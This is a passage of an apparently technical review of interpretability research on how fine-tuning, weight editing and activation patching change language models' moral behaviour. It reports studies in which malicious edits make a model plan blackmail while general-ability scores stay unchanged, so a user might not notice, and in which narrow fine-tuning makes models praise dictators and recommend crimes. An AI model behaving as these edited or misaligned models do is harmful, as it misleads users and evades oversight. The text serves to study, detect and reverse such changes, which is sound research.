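Adding a multiple of w to the weights of the original model, or of another model fine-tuned from it, should strengthen the trait, and subtracting one should weaken it.

Subtracting the weights of two copies trained on opposite behaviour helps to remove what both learned. Suppose training on flattering answers changes the weights by s + c, where s comes from the flattery and c from the answers' format and subject. If training on the opposite answers changes them by −s + c, the difference is 2s and c cancels. Real training won't separate the two this neatly, but the subtraction should still remove part of c.

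The researchers compared changing the weights with activation steering, which instead adds a vector to the model's internal signals. On tests of sycophancy that differed from the training questions, changing the weights worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer rather than just its tone. The test closest to moral choice used multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. Steering the weights towards "evilness" carried over to direct answers better than activation steering did. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering more often produced a final choice that didn't match the reasoning, although the results depended heavily on the format.

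In another test, which measured refusal, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics questions that it never refused, then added a weight direction derived from a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests. This helped the model refuse harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, whereas activation steering from the same refusal data did not work. The researchers checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so they may have missed damage. In a comment on the post, a reader described informally replicating the method on a model with 0.6 billion parameters to change how much importance it gives to authority in moral judgements. The model's verdicts moved in the intended direction, but several activation methods scored higher on the reader's overall measure.

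### Editing an agent's behaviour

Researchers originally developed model editing to correct facts. An editor specifies a subject, a relation and a new object, such as a different capital for a country, and tries to change that answer without changing others. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies the same approach to moral behaviour. The subject becomes a situation, such as a security guard who sees someone shoplifting, and the object becomes what the model says it would do. An edit might replace "I apprehend the shoplifter and contact the authorities" with a plan to blackmail the shoplifter. A second kind of edit keeps the behaviour the same and changes how the model judges it.

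One of their methods, ROME (short for Rank-One Model Editing), changes a feed-forward matrix. To see why one direction can be enough, suppose the matrix W receives the vector k when the model reads about the situation, and the editor wants it to output v instead of Wk. The rank-one change

W' = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

does this exactly, because W'k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. An input perpendicular to k gives the same output as before. An input that partly overlaps with k receives part of the change, so an edit to one situation can spill over into others. ROME uses a refined version of this formula that takes account of the inputs the matrix normally receives.

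Huang and colleagues also used a restricted form of fine-tuning and, for comparison, in-context editing, which puts the desired behaviour into the prompt without changing the weights. They tested nine open models and 20 proprietary ones on BehaviorBench, a collection of 1,001 scenarios. In the open models, both methods that changed the weights usually produced the intended behaviour more reliably than the prompt did, whether the aim was benevolent or malicious. The proprietary models could be edited only through the prompt, and they followed benevolent instructions much more readily than malicious ones.

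Huang and colleagues made a single edit to the model and measured how often it agreed with the benchmark's moral labels on other scenarios. One malicious edit aimed at a single situation could change the model's answers across many others. Verdicts about justice and virtue changed most, those about duties changed least, and those about common-sense morality fell in between. This result differs from that of the noise experiments, where the disturbance had no moral target.

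General ability hardly changed. The extended version of *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) gives these accuracy scores for Llama-3-8B, averaged over five edits:

| Edit | Yes-or-no facts | Open factual questions | School mathematics | Logical inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 33.0% | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| Malicious, ROME | 61.8% | 33.5% | 99.6% | 84.6% |
| Malicious, fine-tuning | 61.2% | 33.2% | 99.6% | 85.1% |

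A user who noticed no loss of knowledge or reasoning might therefore not suspect an edit. The scores also make it unlikely that the edits changed moral answers merely by breaking the model. However, a mathematics score of 99.6% is surprisingly high for a model of this size, so that test, as scored, may have been too easy to reveal any damage.

These results don't show that the edits changed the model's moral priorities. Ji's copied column passed a simple test of moral choice by substituting the answer to another question, and an edited language model could similarly have become more likely to answer "wrong" regardless of the case. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one of the ambiguous dilemmas, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. BehaviorBench counts refusing as the good action, but many people would disagree, so lower "moral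 accuracy" on such cases means less agreement with the benchmark, not necessarily a moral decline.

### Emergent misalignment

Unlike behaviour editing, where the researcher chooses the moral change, emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 6,000 examples of such code were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

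Researchers usually measure the effect by having another model rate free-text answers for alignment with human values and for coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. The test measures how often a model gives harmful answers to mostly harmless questions. It does not measure how the model chooses between competing moral considerations or whether it refuses requests.

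The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues originally found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the eight were picked after the results were known, because they showed interesting behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a much stronger effect in OLMo 3 7B. More than 95% of the model's answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but more than 40% were misaligned after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. For the version trained on career advice, questions about safety and harm generally produced the most misaligned answers, but so did some everyday questions about other people.

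Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

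Different training data may explain why these results seem at odds with the 40% rate in a seven-billion-parameter model. Bad career advice resembles the evaluation questions much more closely than insecure code does. Nadaf's own runs on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also suggest that insecure code is a weak trigger for misalignment at this scale. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the supposedly harmless educational framing.

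Nadaf detected a difference between the two framings in the first training step. He defined a margin for questions unrelated to code as the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The first step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with the gradient of this margin, which is small but about 6,600 times larger than the 0.0000029 for a random direction. On the same code, the insecure framing pushed slightly harder towards misalignment than the educational one. But ordinary chat data gave an even higher cosine, 0.0233, so the direction of the first step can't by itself explain why some data make a model harmful and others don't.

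### A single rank-one adapter

Broad misalignment doesn't require a complicated weight change. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training one rank-one LoRA adapter on risky financial advice. In such an adapter, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the adapter adds

(α/r) × (a · x) × b

to the output of its matrix, where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor. Every input x receives the same direction b, and only the amount varies. But low rank does not imply a small change. Rao and colleagues set α to 256 for the rank-one adapter and to 64 for a rank-32 adapter. Under the usual formula above, the multiplier is 256 in the first case and 2 in the second.

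The models' refusal rate on a standard test of harmful requests changed little, even though they gave harmful answers to benign questions. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the loss of safeguards, which other researchers have caused by changing very few parameters.

Rao and colleagues also found that superficial features of the data could distort the results. A few dozen examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent it from returning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

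Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sharp turn in the adapter's path through weight space. Rao and colleagues looked for such turns by comparing the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps before and after. They found one near step 200, but the model's behaviour did not change then. Later phases of training showed repeated peaks in this measure whether the model was becoming safer or more harmful, so the shape of the path was a poor guide to how the model would behave.

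### A shared direction inside misaligned models

Results from activations are more consistent across models. In experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, researchers averaged the residual stream over a misaligned model's harmful answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers. When they added this difference to the original chat model's activations, up to half of its answers became misaligned. They then took a direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice with nine rank-one adapters and removed it from the activations of a model fine-tuned on dangerous sports advice with 336 rank-32 adapters. This reduced the second model's misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%.

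A rank-one adapter that causes misalignment does not write this same direction into the residual stream, although one would expect it to. At the same layer, the adapter's output vector b and the activation direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04. Two random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so b and the activation direction are close to unrelated by this measure.

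Simple geometry shows how they could still have the same effect. Let g, p and q be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and suppose that only movement along g makes answers more harmful. Now take

b₁ = 0.2g + 0.98p

b₂ = 0.2g + 0.98q

Both have a length of about 1 and move the model equally far along g, but their dot product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they look almost unrelated.

The experiments support part of this explanation. Removing the activation direction from b cut misalignment by 30%, so the component the two vectors share contributes to misalignment. Removing it from the residual stream at that layer cut misalignment by 76%, so later or wider effects of the adapter must also contribute to the shared direction. Adding each vector separately to the original model provided further evidence, as the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine similarity of up to 0.42, ten times that of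 the vectors themselves.

Nadaf looked for the shared structure before any harmful training. He had the original model read the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded the difference in activations. The differences for four unrelated subject areas lay in overlapping groups of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

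The same intervention on weights failed. When Nadaf removed these directions from the weight gradient during training, the rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without this. Training evidently changed the weights in other ways that led to the same activations. The intervention on activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. All of these results come from one model, so it isn't clear how widely they apply.

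Nadaf also measured the curvature along the weight changes common to three misaligned models. The total was 6.9 times that of a matched random set, so flat directions do not explain why narrow training could move a model so easily. This agrees with the earlier finding that harmful fine-tuning moves a model along a steeper path than noise does.

### Adapter rank

If a single direction can carry misalignment, an adapter's limited capacity might help to cause it. FAR.AI tested this idea in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025). A low-rank adapter may have too little capacity to learn the details of insecure code, so training could instead amplify a general tendency towards harmful behaviour that the model already has. A high-rank adapter has enough capacity for the details. Misalignment should then be greatest at intermediate ranks, because a very low-rank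 adapter would learn too little of anything.

The researchers trained adapters for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times at each rank. The adapters became steadily better at predicting insecure code as the rank rose, while average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, as predicted. But the overall misalignment rate was only around 2%, and two of the questions ("what is your wish" and one about making a quick buck) accounted for most of the effect.

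Two features of the method could also have lowered the misalignment rate at high ranks. Above rank 192, the researchers rounded the model's weights to four bits to save memory, so those runs differed in more than rank. And models that had learned the coding task better answered ordinary questions with code more often. The judge tended to rate such answers as incoherent, and incoherent answers did not count as misaligned. Misalignment persisted at the highest ranks, so limited capacity can't be the only cause.

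### Different weight changes, the same behaviour

Networks with nearly identical weights can make opposite moral choices, and very different weight changes can produce the same behaviour. In Ji's pilot, moving the weights along either the gradient or the path towards the other copy eventually made every network choose the larger group, but only one of these changes damaged the networks' ability to count.

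Language models show the same pattern on other tasks. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) compares the LoRA changes from training separately on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school mathematics problems. Although the tasks are similar, the cosine similarity between the changes was close to zero in every layer. The changes moved into a shared set of directions when training included a penalty that drew them together.

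In an extreme case from image classification, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, studied seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They found that adapters trained for the same task on different versions were nearly perpendicular, yet each worked on its own model. This is partly because a network's internal coordinates are arbitrary. An attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector k through their dot product, and if we rotate both by the same matrix R, then (Rq) · (Rk) = q · k. Two models can therefore do the same calculation in different coordinates, and training them on the same task will change their weights differently. Under idealised assumptions, Kawamoto and colleagues calculate that the typical cosine between two such adapters would be at most about 0.007.

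This is only an analogy for moral fine-tuning, where the copies usually start from the same weights and share the same coordinates. For separate training runs on one model and one task, Kawamoto and colleagues expect some positive similarity, because every run begins with the same gradient. That may be why *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* had some success detecting emergent misalignment from weights alone. It measured the cosine between a model's weight change and an "evil" direction, and with a few exceptions the cosine was higher after training on harmful data than after training on control data. A high value is therefore a reason to test a model's behaviour more closely, but a low value offers much less reassurance, because training can produce the same harmful answers through a weight change in a different direction.

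## Copying activations from one model into another

Comparing two models' weights is a poor way to find out where a behaviour comes from, because models can give the same harmful answers after weight changes that look unrelated. Cross-model patching instead compares the models' activations by copying them from one model into the other.

### The procedure

Suppose one model keeps a promise in some dilemma and a related model breaks it. To test whether the signal at layer 20 carries the difference, a researcher would take these steps:

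1. Run the promise-keeping model on the dilemma and save its residual stream after layer 20.
2. Run the promise-breaking model on exactly the same text and record its logit margin.
3. Run the promise-breaking model again, but overwrite its residual stream after layer 20 with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and record the new margin.

The researcher can then try other layers and other dilemmas, or copy in the opposite direction.

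If the researcher copies the residual stream at every token position, the receiving model's first 20 layers no longer affect the answer. The result is a hybrid made of the first 20 layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other. Some researchers build such hybrids deliberately and call the technique model stitching. Copying the stream at only the final token is less drastic, because later layers can still use the receiving model's activations at earlier tokens. Copying the output of one attention head replaces much less, since the rest of the stream still comes from the receiving model.

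The result can depend on which tokens' activations are copied. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models with their further-trained versions on two kinds of judgement: whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and whether a statement is true. For two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, stitching the checkpoints together suggested that the weights responsible for the change in authorship judgements were in the early layers. But from about halfway through the network, copying activations from one checkpoint to another transferred the change when they were taken from the tokens after the text, but not from the text itself. If moral judgements work the same way, patching the description of a dilemma and patching the question after it could lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer.

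### Recovery and flips

Researchers often score a patch by the share of the difference between two runs that it restores. *Decoded but Unused* gives the formula as

R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Here "clean" is the score of the run that supplies the activations, "corrupt" is the original score of the run that receives them, and "patched" is the receiving run's score after they are copied in. The names come from experiments on a single model in which the receiving run had a corrupted prompt. In cross-model patching, they don't imply that either model is faulty.

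Suppose the score is the margin in favour of keeping the promise. If the supplying model has a margin of 4 and the patch raises the receiving model's margin from −2 to 1, then R = (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, and the receiving model switches to keeping the promise. If the supplying model has a margin of 1 and the patch raises the receiving model's margin from −5 to −2, R is again 3/6 = 0.5, but the receiving model still breaks the promise. Its probability of keeping it rises from 0.7% to 12%.

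When the two models prefer opposite answers, the patch causes a flip only if

R > −corrupt / (clean − corrupt)

This threshold is 0.33 in the first example and 0.83 in the second. An average R therefore doesn't show how many answers changed, and a patch with a large R may change no answers.

R is also unstable when the two original scores are close. If they are 0 and 0.1, an accidental shift of 0.3 gives an R of 3. *Decoded but Unused* therefore calculated R only where the scores differed by at least two logits, which left 83 of its 100 dilemmas.

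In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers copied activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model along 16 directions, on a task unrelated to ethics. The patched model reached 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. This percentage differs from R because it doesn't subtract the base model's accuracy, which was 36.3%. If the fine-tuned model's accuracy were 80%, for example, reaching 92% of it would mean an accuracy of 73.6% and an R of 0.85. When the researchers copied a different set of coordinates, which they had expected to matter, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. A failed patch may therefore mean only that the researcher copied the wrong part of the activations.

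### Why the models need a common origin

A network's internal coordinates are arbitrary, as the rotated attention heads showed. One model might represent the presence of a promise mainly in its 7th coordinate and another in its 900th. Copying the first model's activations into the second would then put the promise signal in a coordinate that later layers use for something else. A high CKA similarity score doesn't rule out this mismatch, because CKA ignores rotations.

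Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights begin with the same activation coordinates, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little for those coordinates to drift far apart. The models also normally share an architecture and a tokeniser, so their layers and token positions correspond. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, who patched between different models to study hidden triggers, lacked this advantage and first had to train a mapping from one model's activations to the other's.

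Two models with a common origin may not still share a coordinate system after extensive training. *Decoded but Unused* reports no cosines between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, on the grounds that separate checkpoints have arbitrarily rotated coordinate systems. A practical check is to test the patched model on unrelated questions, since its general ability should collapse if the later layers cannot use the copied activations.

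### Copied signals and copied weights

A successful patch shows that a component's output carries the difference between two models, but not that training changed the component itself. Suppose fine-tuning doubles a signal in layer 5 from 1 to 2, and a head in layer 20 multiplies it by 3 in both models. The head's output is 3 in the base model and 6 in the fine-tuned one. Copying the fine-tuned output into the base model transfers the whole effect, although training never changed the head's weights.

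Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, distinguish the two possibilities by copying a component's weights instead of its output. In the example above, copying the weights of the layer 20 head would change nothing. To screen many components quickly, they estimate the effect of copying each one's weights with the same linear approximation that gives Δm, applied to a different score.

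Sun and colleagues study how well a model follows instructions. The weights that contributed most tended to be in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered the resulting signals and later components turned them into text. Sun and colleagues score most patches by how closely an internal signal aligns with a direction associated with following instructions. A high score means the patch restored the signal, but researchers still have to check the text separately.

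### The Knobe effect

Raimondi and colleagues' study of the Knobe effect is the clearest cross-model experiment on moral judgement. In one scenario, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. Other scenarios have a helpful side effect that the person cares about just as little. The study measures the Knobe effect as the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

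The test used 80 scenarios, 40 of each kind, with 283 sampled responses per scenario. The researchers compared the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of three models, then copied the pretrained model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model at one layer at a time. The table shows the gap in ratings before and after this patching, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

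| Model | Gap: pretrained | Gap: fine-tuned | Gap: patched (lowest) | MMLU: pretrained | MMLU: fine-tuned | MMLU: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 63.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.7% |

There is strong evidence that the effect appeared during fine-tuning. The gap also grew in three other models, including Llama-3.2-1B (from −0.05 to 1.70) and Gemma-2-27B (from 0.39 to 6.07). Human participants in an earlier experiment had a gap of 3.15. After fine-tuning, all three main models also rated helpful side effects as more intentional than before, so fine-tuning didn't simply make them harsher about harm.

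The evidence that a single layer is responsible is weaker. Raimondi and colleagues describe the patch as replacing one critical layer, but in their algorithm everything up to that layer comes from the pretrained model. Patching after the final layer would leave almost nothing of the fine-tuned model, so the gap would have to fall to about the pretrained level. The useful information is how early in the network the gap disappears. In the text, the researchers describe the relevant layers only as "mid-to-late".

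The patch seems to have undone much more than the Knobe effect. In all three models, it moved MMLU accuracy at least three-quarters of the way back to the pretrained level, which in Mistral was an improvement. Average accuracy over four general tests fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, which Raimondi and colleagues treat as a minor loss. But gains and losses partly cancel in that average. Mistral gained 5.9 points on MMLU and lost 9.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The scores still show that the hybrids worked, which supports the assumption that the two versions of each model share most of their coordinates.

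Oddly, all three patched models had a smaller Knobe effect than the pretrained models that supplied the activations. If we treat the pretrained gap as clean and the fine-tuned gap as corrupt, the recovery formula gives R = (0 − 1.60)/(0.24 − 1.60), or about 1.18, for Llama, 1.04 for Mistral and 1.14 for Gemma. One reason may be that the table gives the lowest gap found at any layer, which favours layers where the gap happened to be small. A patched model that gave nearly the same rating to every scenario would also have no gap, and the researchers report the gap after patching without the ratings behind it. Testing the chosen layer on new scenarios would show whether the result holds.

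*Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses a similar single-layer swap to study the preference for responses that people had labelled as better. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 80 pairs of responses and scores each patch by the difference in log-probability between the two responses. The tuned model's middle-layer activations shifted the base model most towards the preferred responses. Here too, a middle layer's activations include the effects of training on earlier layers, so a peak in the middle doesn't mean that training changed only the middle layers.

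### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Fine-tuning could create a moral bias by giving a model a new representation or by changing how it uses an existing one. The experiments in *Decoded but Unused* support the second explanation for one model, Gemma-3-4B. The researchers took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract account of each. After each account, they asked the model whether the actions were justified and scored its response as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

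| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe at telling sympathetic from condemning accounts | 92% | 97% |
| Average rise in the Yes margin from condemning to sympathetic | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas in which the margin rose | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between framing and judgement directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A simple probe could detect the framing in either version's activations, but the framing affected only the instruction-tuned version's verdicts. The last row suggests that this is because instruction tuning turned the framing direction partly towards the judgement direction. The framing direction is the average difference in the residual stream between sympathetic and condemning accounts, and the judgement direction is the difference between the output vectors for "Yes" and "No". In the pretrained model the two are almost perpendicular, so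 a change in framing has little direct effect on the margin.

The effect is fairly specific to moral material. When the researchers used positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather, the cosine at layer 25 was only 0.02. The sympathetic account failed to help in 17 dilemmas, and the wrongdoer told 15 of them, so a model may appear to resist framing because the particular account is unpersuasive.

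To test whether the instruction-tuned model used the framing signal, the researchers patched activations between its runs on two accounts of the same dilemma, one condemning and one sympathetic. They copied the residual stream at the final token, just before layer 20. Copying from the condemning run into the sympathetic run gave an average R of 0.885, and copying in the other direction gave 0.521. The average margin was about −12 for condemning accounts and 0.1 for sympathetic ones, so an R of 0.521 applied to these averages would raise the margin from −12 to about −5.7. The model would still answer "No", even though the patch had restored more than half of the difference.

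Copying only what layer 20's attention added gave an R of 0.135 in each direction, and copying only what its feed-forward block added gave 0.03 in one direction and 0.22 in the other. Most of the useful signal therefore came from earlier layers. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the outputs of ten heads in layers 23 to 25 with their averages, which cut the effect of framing from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads left it at about 12.4.

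None of these patches copied a signal between the pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The evidence that the two differ comes from the measurements in the table, and covers only one pair of models. Ten instruction-tuned models from three families all showed the framing effect, with average shifts of 3.6 to 17.8 logits, but the researchers did not test the pretrained versions of the other nine. The pretrained model may also not have learned to answer questions of this form, in which case its "Yes" margin might have barely changed in response to anything, moral or not. Testing it on plain factual questions in the same format would help to settle this.

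Work on other judgements fits the idea that training changes how a model uses existing information. Laubrock found that probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect it until the models were trained further. However, further training usually made the models' answers worse at separating human from AI texts, even though probes could still tell them apart. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that 13 open models share a small set of directions for moral endorsement. Researchers could find these directions in pretrained models, and supervised fine-tuning reshaped them.

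If moral training mainly connects an existing representation to the answer, a weight change could break the connection while leaving the representation intact. So we can't tell from the probes that withstood noise in the OLMo models whether those models' verdicts would have withstood it too.

### Repairing a model that gives bad medical advice

An exploratory experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tested how much of a model someone must overwrite to reverse a harmful fine-tune. The fine-tuned model, the LoRA version mentioned earlier, gave safe answers to only 3 of 36 medical questions. Copying in the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model raised that to 27.

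The experimenter divided the model into 1,008 units: 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward blocks. They kept the 200 units that the adapter had apparently changed most, patched each one alone, and measured how far this moved the margin towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions. They then combined the best units one at a time, keeping each addition only if it raised the medical margin without reducing performance on a science test too much. This left 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

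A language model that didn't know which method had produced each answer then judged the free-text replies.

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Trained on bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Examples of safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed from the activations | 10 | 8 | 18 |
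| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

If the score is the number of safe answers, the patch's R is (27 − 3)/(30 − 3), or 0.89. The same method worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Copying 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, while the original model gave 24. It worked there only after the experimenter relaxed the limit on changes to the science score.

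Seventeen randomly chosen units moved the medical margin by only 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the selected heads, so the choice of heads mattered. But the selected heads also raised the margin on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the medical gain may be a general shift towards correct answers. The experimenter also says the adapter changed only feed-forward weights. This is hard to reconcile with the first selection step, which ranked units by how much the adapter had changed them and still let 17 attention heads through, and it makes the explanation of where training stored the change less reliable than the finding that behaviour changed.

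Installing the bad behaviour was harder than removing it. The experimenter averaged the difference between the two models' activations and added this direction to the original model. On multiple-choice questions, the average margin for the safe answer fell from 25.1 to −0.2, so by this measure the model no longer preferred safe advice. A random direction of the same size left the margin at 19.9. In free text, the model still gave safe answers to 9 of 15 questions, compared with 14 before the change and 12 with the random direction. A patch that removes the preference for safe answers in multiple-choice questions may therefore affect ordinary conversation much less. The experimenter did not copy heads from the bad model into the original, which would have been a more direct test of installing the bad behaviour.

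The experiment used one random seed and one kind of training data, and it measured the safety of medical advice rather than choices between moral considerations.

### Mixed results on legal principles

A similar attempt to transfer legal reasoning mostly failed. The experimenter gave open models the facts of landmark US Supreme Court cases and asked them to rule on each using five principles: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. A language model had scored how strongly each principle influenced the court's actual opinion. The experimenter identified the layers in the instruction-tuned models that best predicted these scores, then copied activations from those layers into the corresponding pretrained models.

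Copying activations restored behaviour like that of the instruction-tuned model only in Gemma-2-27B. Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception. With the patch, its pretrained version named relevant principles in 10 of 12 test cases, compared with 7 of 12 for the instruction-tuned version. This is another case of a hybrid outperforming the model that supplied its activations, so it is weak evidence that the patch transferred a particular skill. The other patched models mostly produced incoherent text or spam.

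The copied layers may still have contained legal information despite these failures. A pretrained model may be unable to use that information to write a coherent legal opinion, which is much harder than choosing between "Yes" and "No". The activations also went from the instruction-tuned model into the pretrained one, whereas Raimondi and colleagues copied in the opposite direction. Removing the effects of fine-tuning may be easier than adding them to a pretrained model, as it was in the medical experiment.

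The legal results also seem to conflict with *Decoded but Unused*, because the legal principles were detectable in most of the instruction-tuned models but not in most of the pretrained ones. However, the legal task was much harder. A probe for sympathetic or condemning framing only has to separate two deliberately contrasting accounts. The legal probes had to predict five numerical scores from thousands of activation values, with only 49 cases, so they could easily have missed information that was there.

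### Agents trained on moral and selfish rewards

No one appears to have published an experiment that copies activations between an agent trained on moral rewards and one trained on selfish rewards. It is therefore unknown how many components someone would have to replace to make one agent choose like the other.

The nearest results come from other kinds of intervention. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) describes steering the residual stream of a single model in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Singh's work on personas is closer because it took a direction from the difference between a morally trained model and the untrained original, then added it to the original. But this transfers one average difference rather than the signal for each prompt, and neither model had been trained to act selfishly.

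Singh's selfish and moral versions of Gemma-2-27B would meet the technical requirements, since both are LoRA models built on the same frozen weights. They might still be a poor choice, because the original model already cooperated in nearly every round and the two versions may rarely make different moves. When they make the same move, the difference between the clean and corrupt scores could be close to zero, and R would be uninformative. A useful experiment would need two agents that reliably choose differently, for example when deciding whether to betray a partner who has just cooperated.

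Copying the whole residual stream at a late layer would almost certainly reverse the choice, because it would replace nearly all of one agent's calculation with the other's. A more informative test would copy the output of one head or one layer at a time, then increasingly large groups, and count the reversals in both directions. Replacing a single component would probably leave the choice unchanged in many cases, since other components may carry the same information or compensate for the one replaced. A control could copy the same components from a third agent trained on random rewards. If that reversed as many choices, the original reversals would not be evidence that the components carried the effects of moral training.

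## Why replacing one component often leaves the moral answer unchanged

If a researcher replaces one attention head and the model's moral answer stays the same, that head may have contributed only a small part of the margin by which the model preferred that answer. Another component may carry the same information, or later layers may make up for the loss. The head may also have had nothing to do with the answer. Researchers can often distinguish these explanations by measuring the margin and intervening on several components at once, but not by recording only which answer the model selected.

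### Ten heads and a margin of 4

Suppose a model's logit for keeping a promise is 4 higher than its logit for breaking it, and ten attention heads each contribute 0.4 to that margin. Removing one head reduces the margin to 3.6, and the probability of keeping the promise falls from 98.2% to 97.3%. Removing nine leaves a margin of 0.4, so keeping the promise is still more likely, and removing all ten produces a tie.

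Cross-model patching can have a larger effect, because the replacement signal may favour the other answer. Suppose each of the same ten heads contributes −0.4 in a related model that breaks the promise. Each swap then changes one head's contribution from 0.4 to −0.4, lowering the margin by 0.8.

| Heads reversed | Margin | Probability of keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 96% |
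| 3 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 6 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 10 | −4.0 | 2% |

Reversing any one of the ten heads never flips the answer, but reversing any six always does. A researcher who reversed the heads one at a time and counted flips would find none, even though the ten heads together produce the whole preference. Each reversal still shifts the margin by a small amount, and reversing several heads shifts it by the sum of those amounts.

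### Several copies of one signal

Suppose two heads each detect the promise, and a later neuron adds 4 to the margin if it receives the signal from at least one of them. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other still activates the neuron, but removing both takes away the whole margin. So when components duplicate each other, removing them together has a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

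The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose the promise-breaking model has the same neuron, but neither of its heads detects the promise. Copying one of its heads into the promise-keeping model has no effect. Copying one head from the promise-keeping model into the promise-breaking model activates the neuron and adds the full 4. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that this arrangement, which engineers call an OR gate, hides components from searches that work by corrupting a signal. If a patch does nothing in one direction, the other direction is worth trying before ruling the head out.

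### Self-repair

Removing a component can also change what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model had to complete factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, so the results don't concern moral choice.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when that output goes straight to the unembedding step. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenters replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers recompute theirs. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should usually be at least as large because the later layers also lose a useful input.

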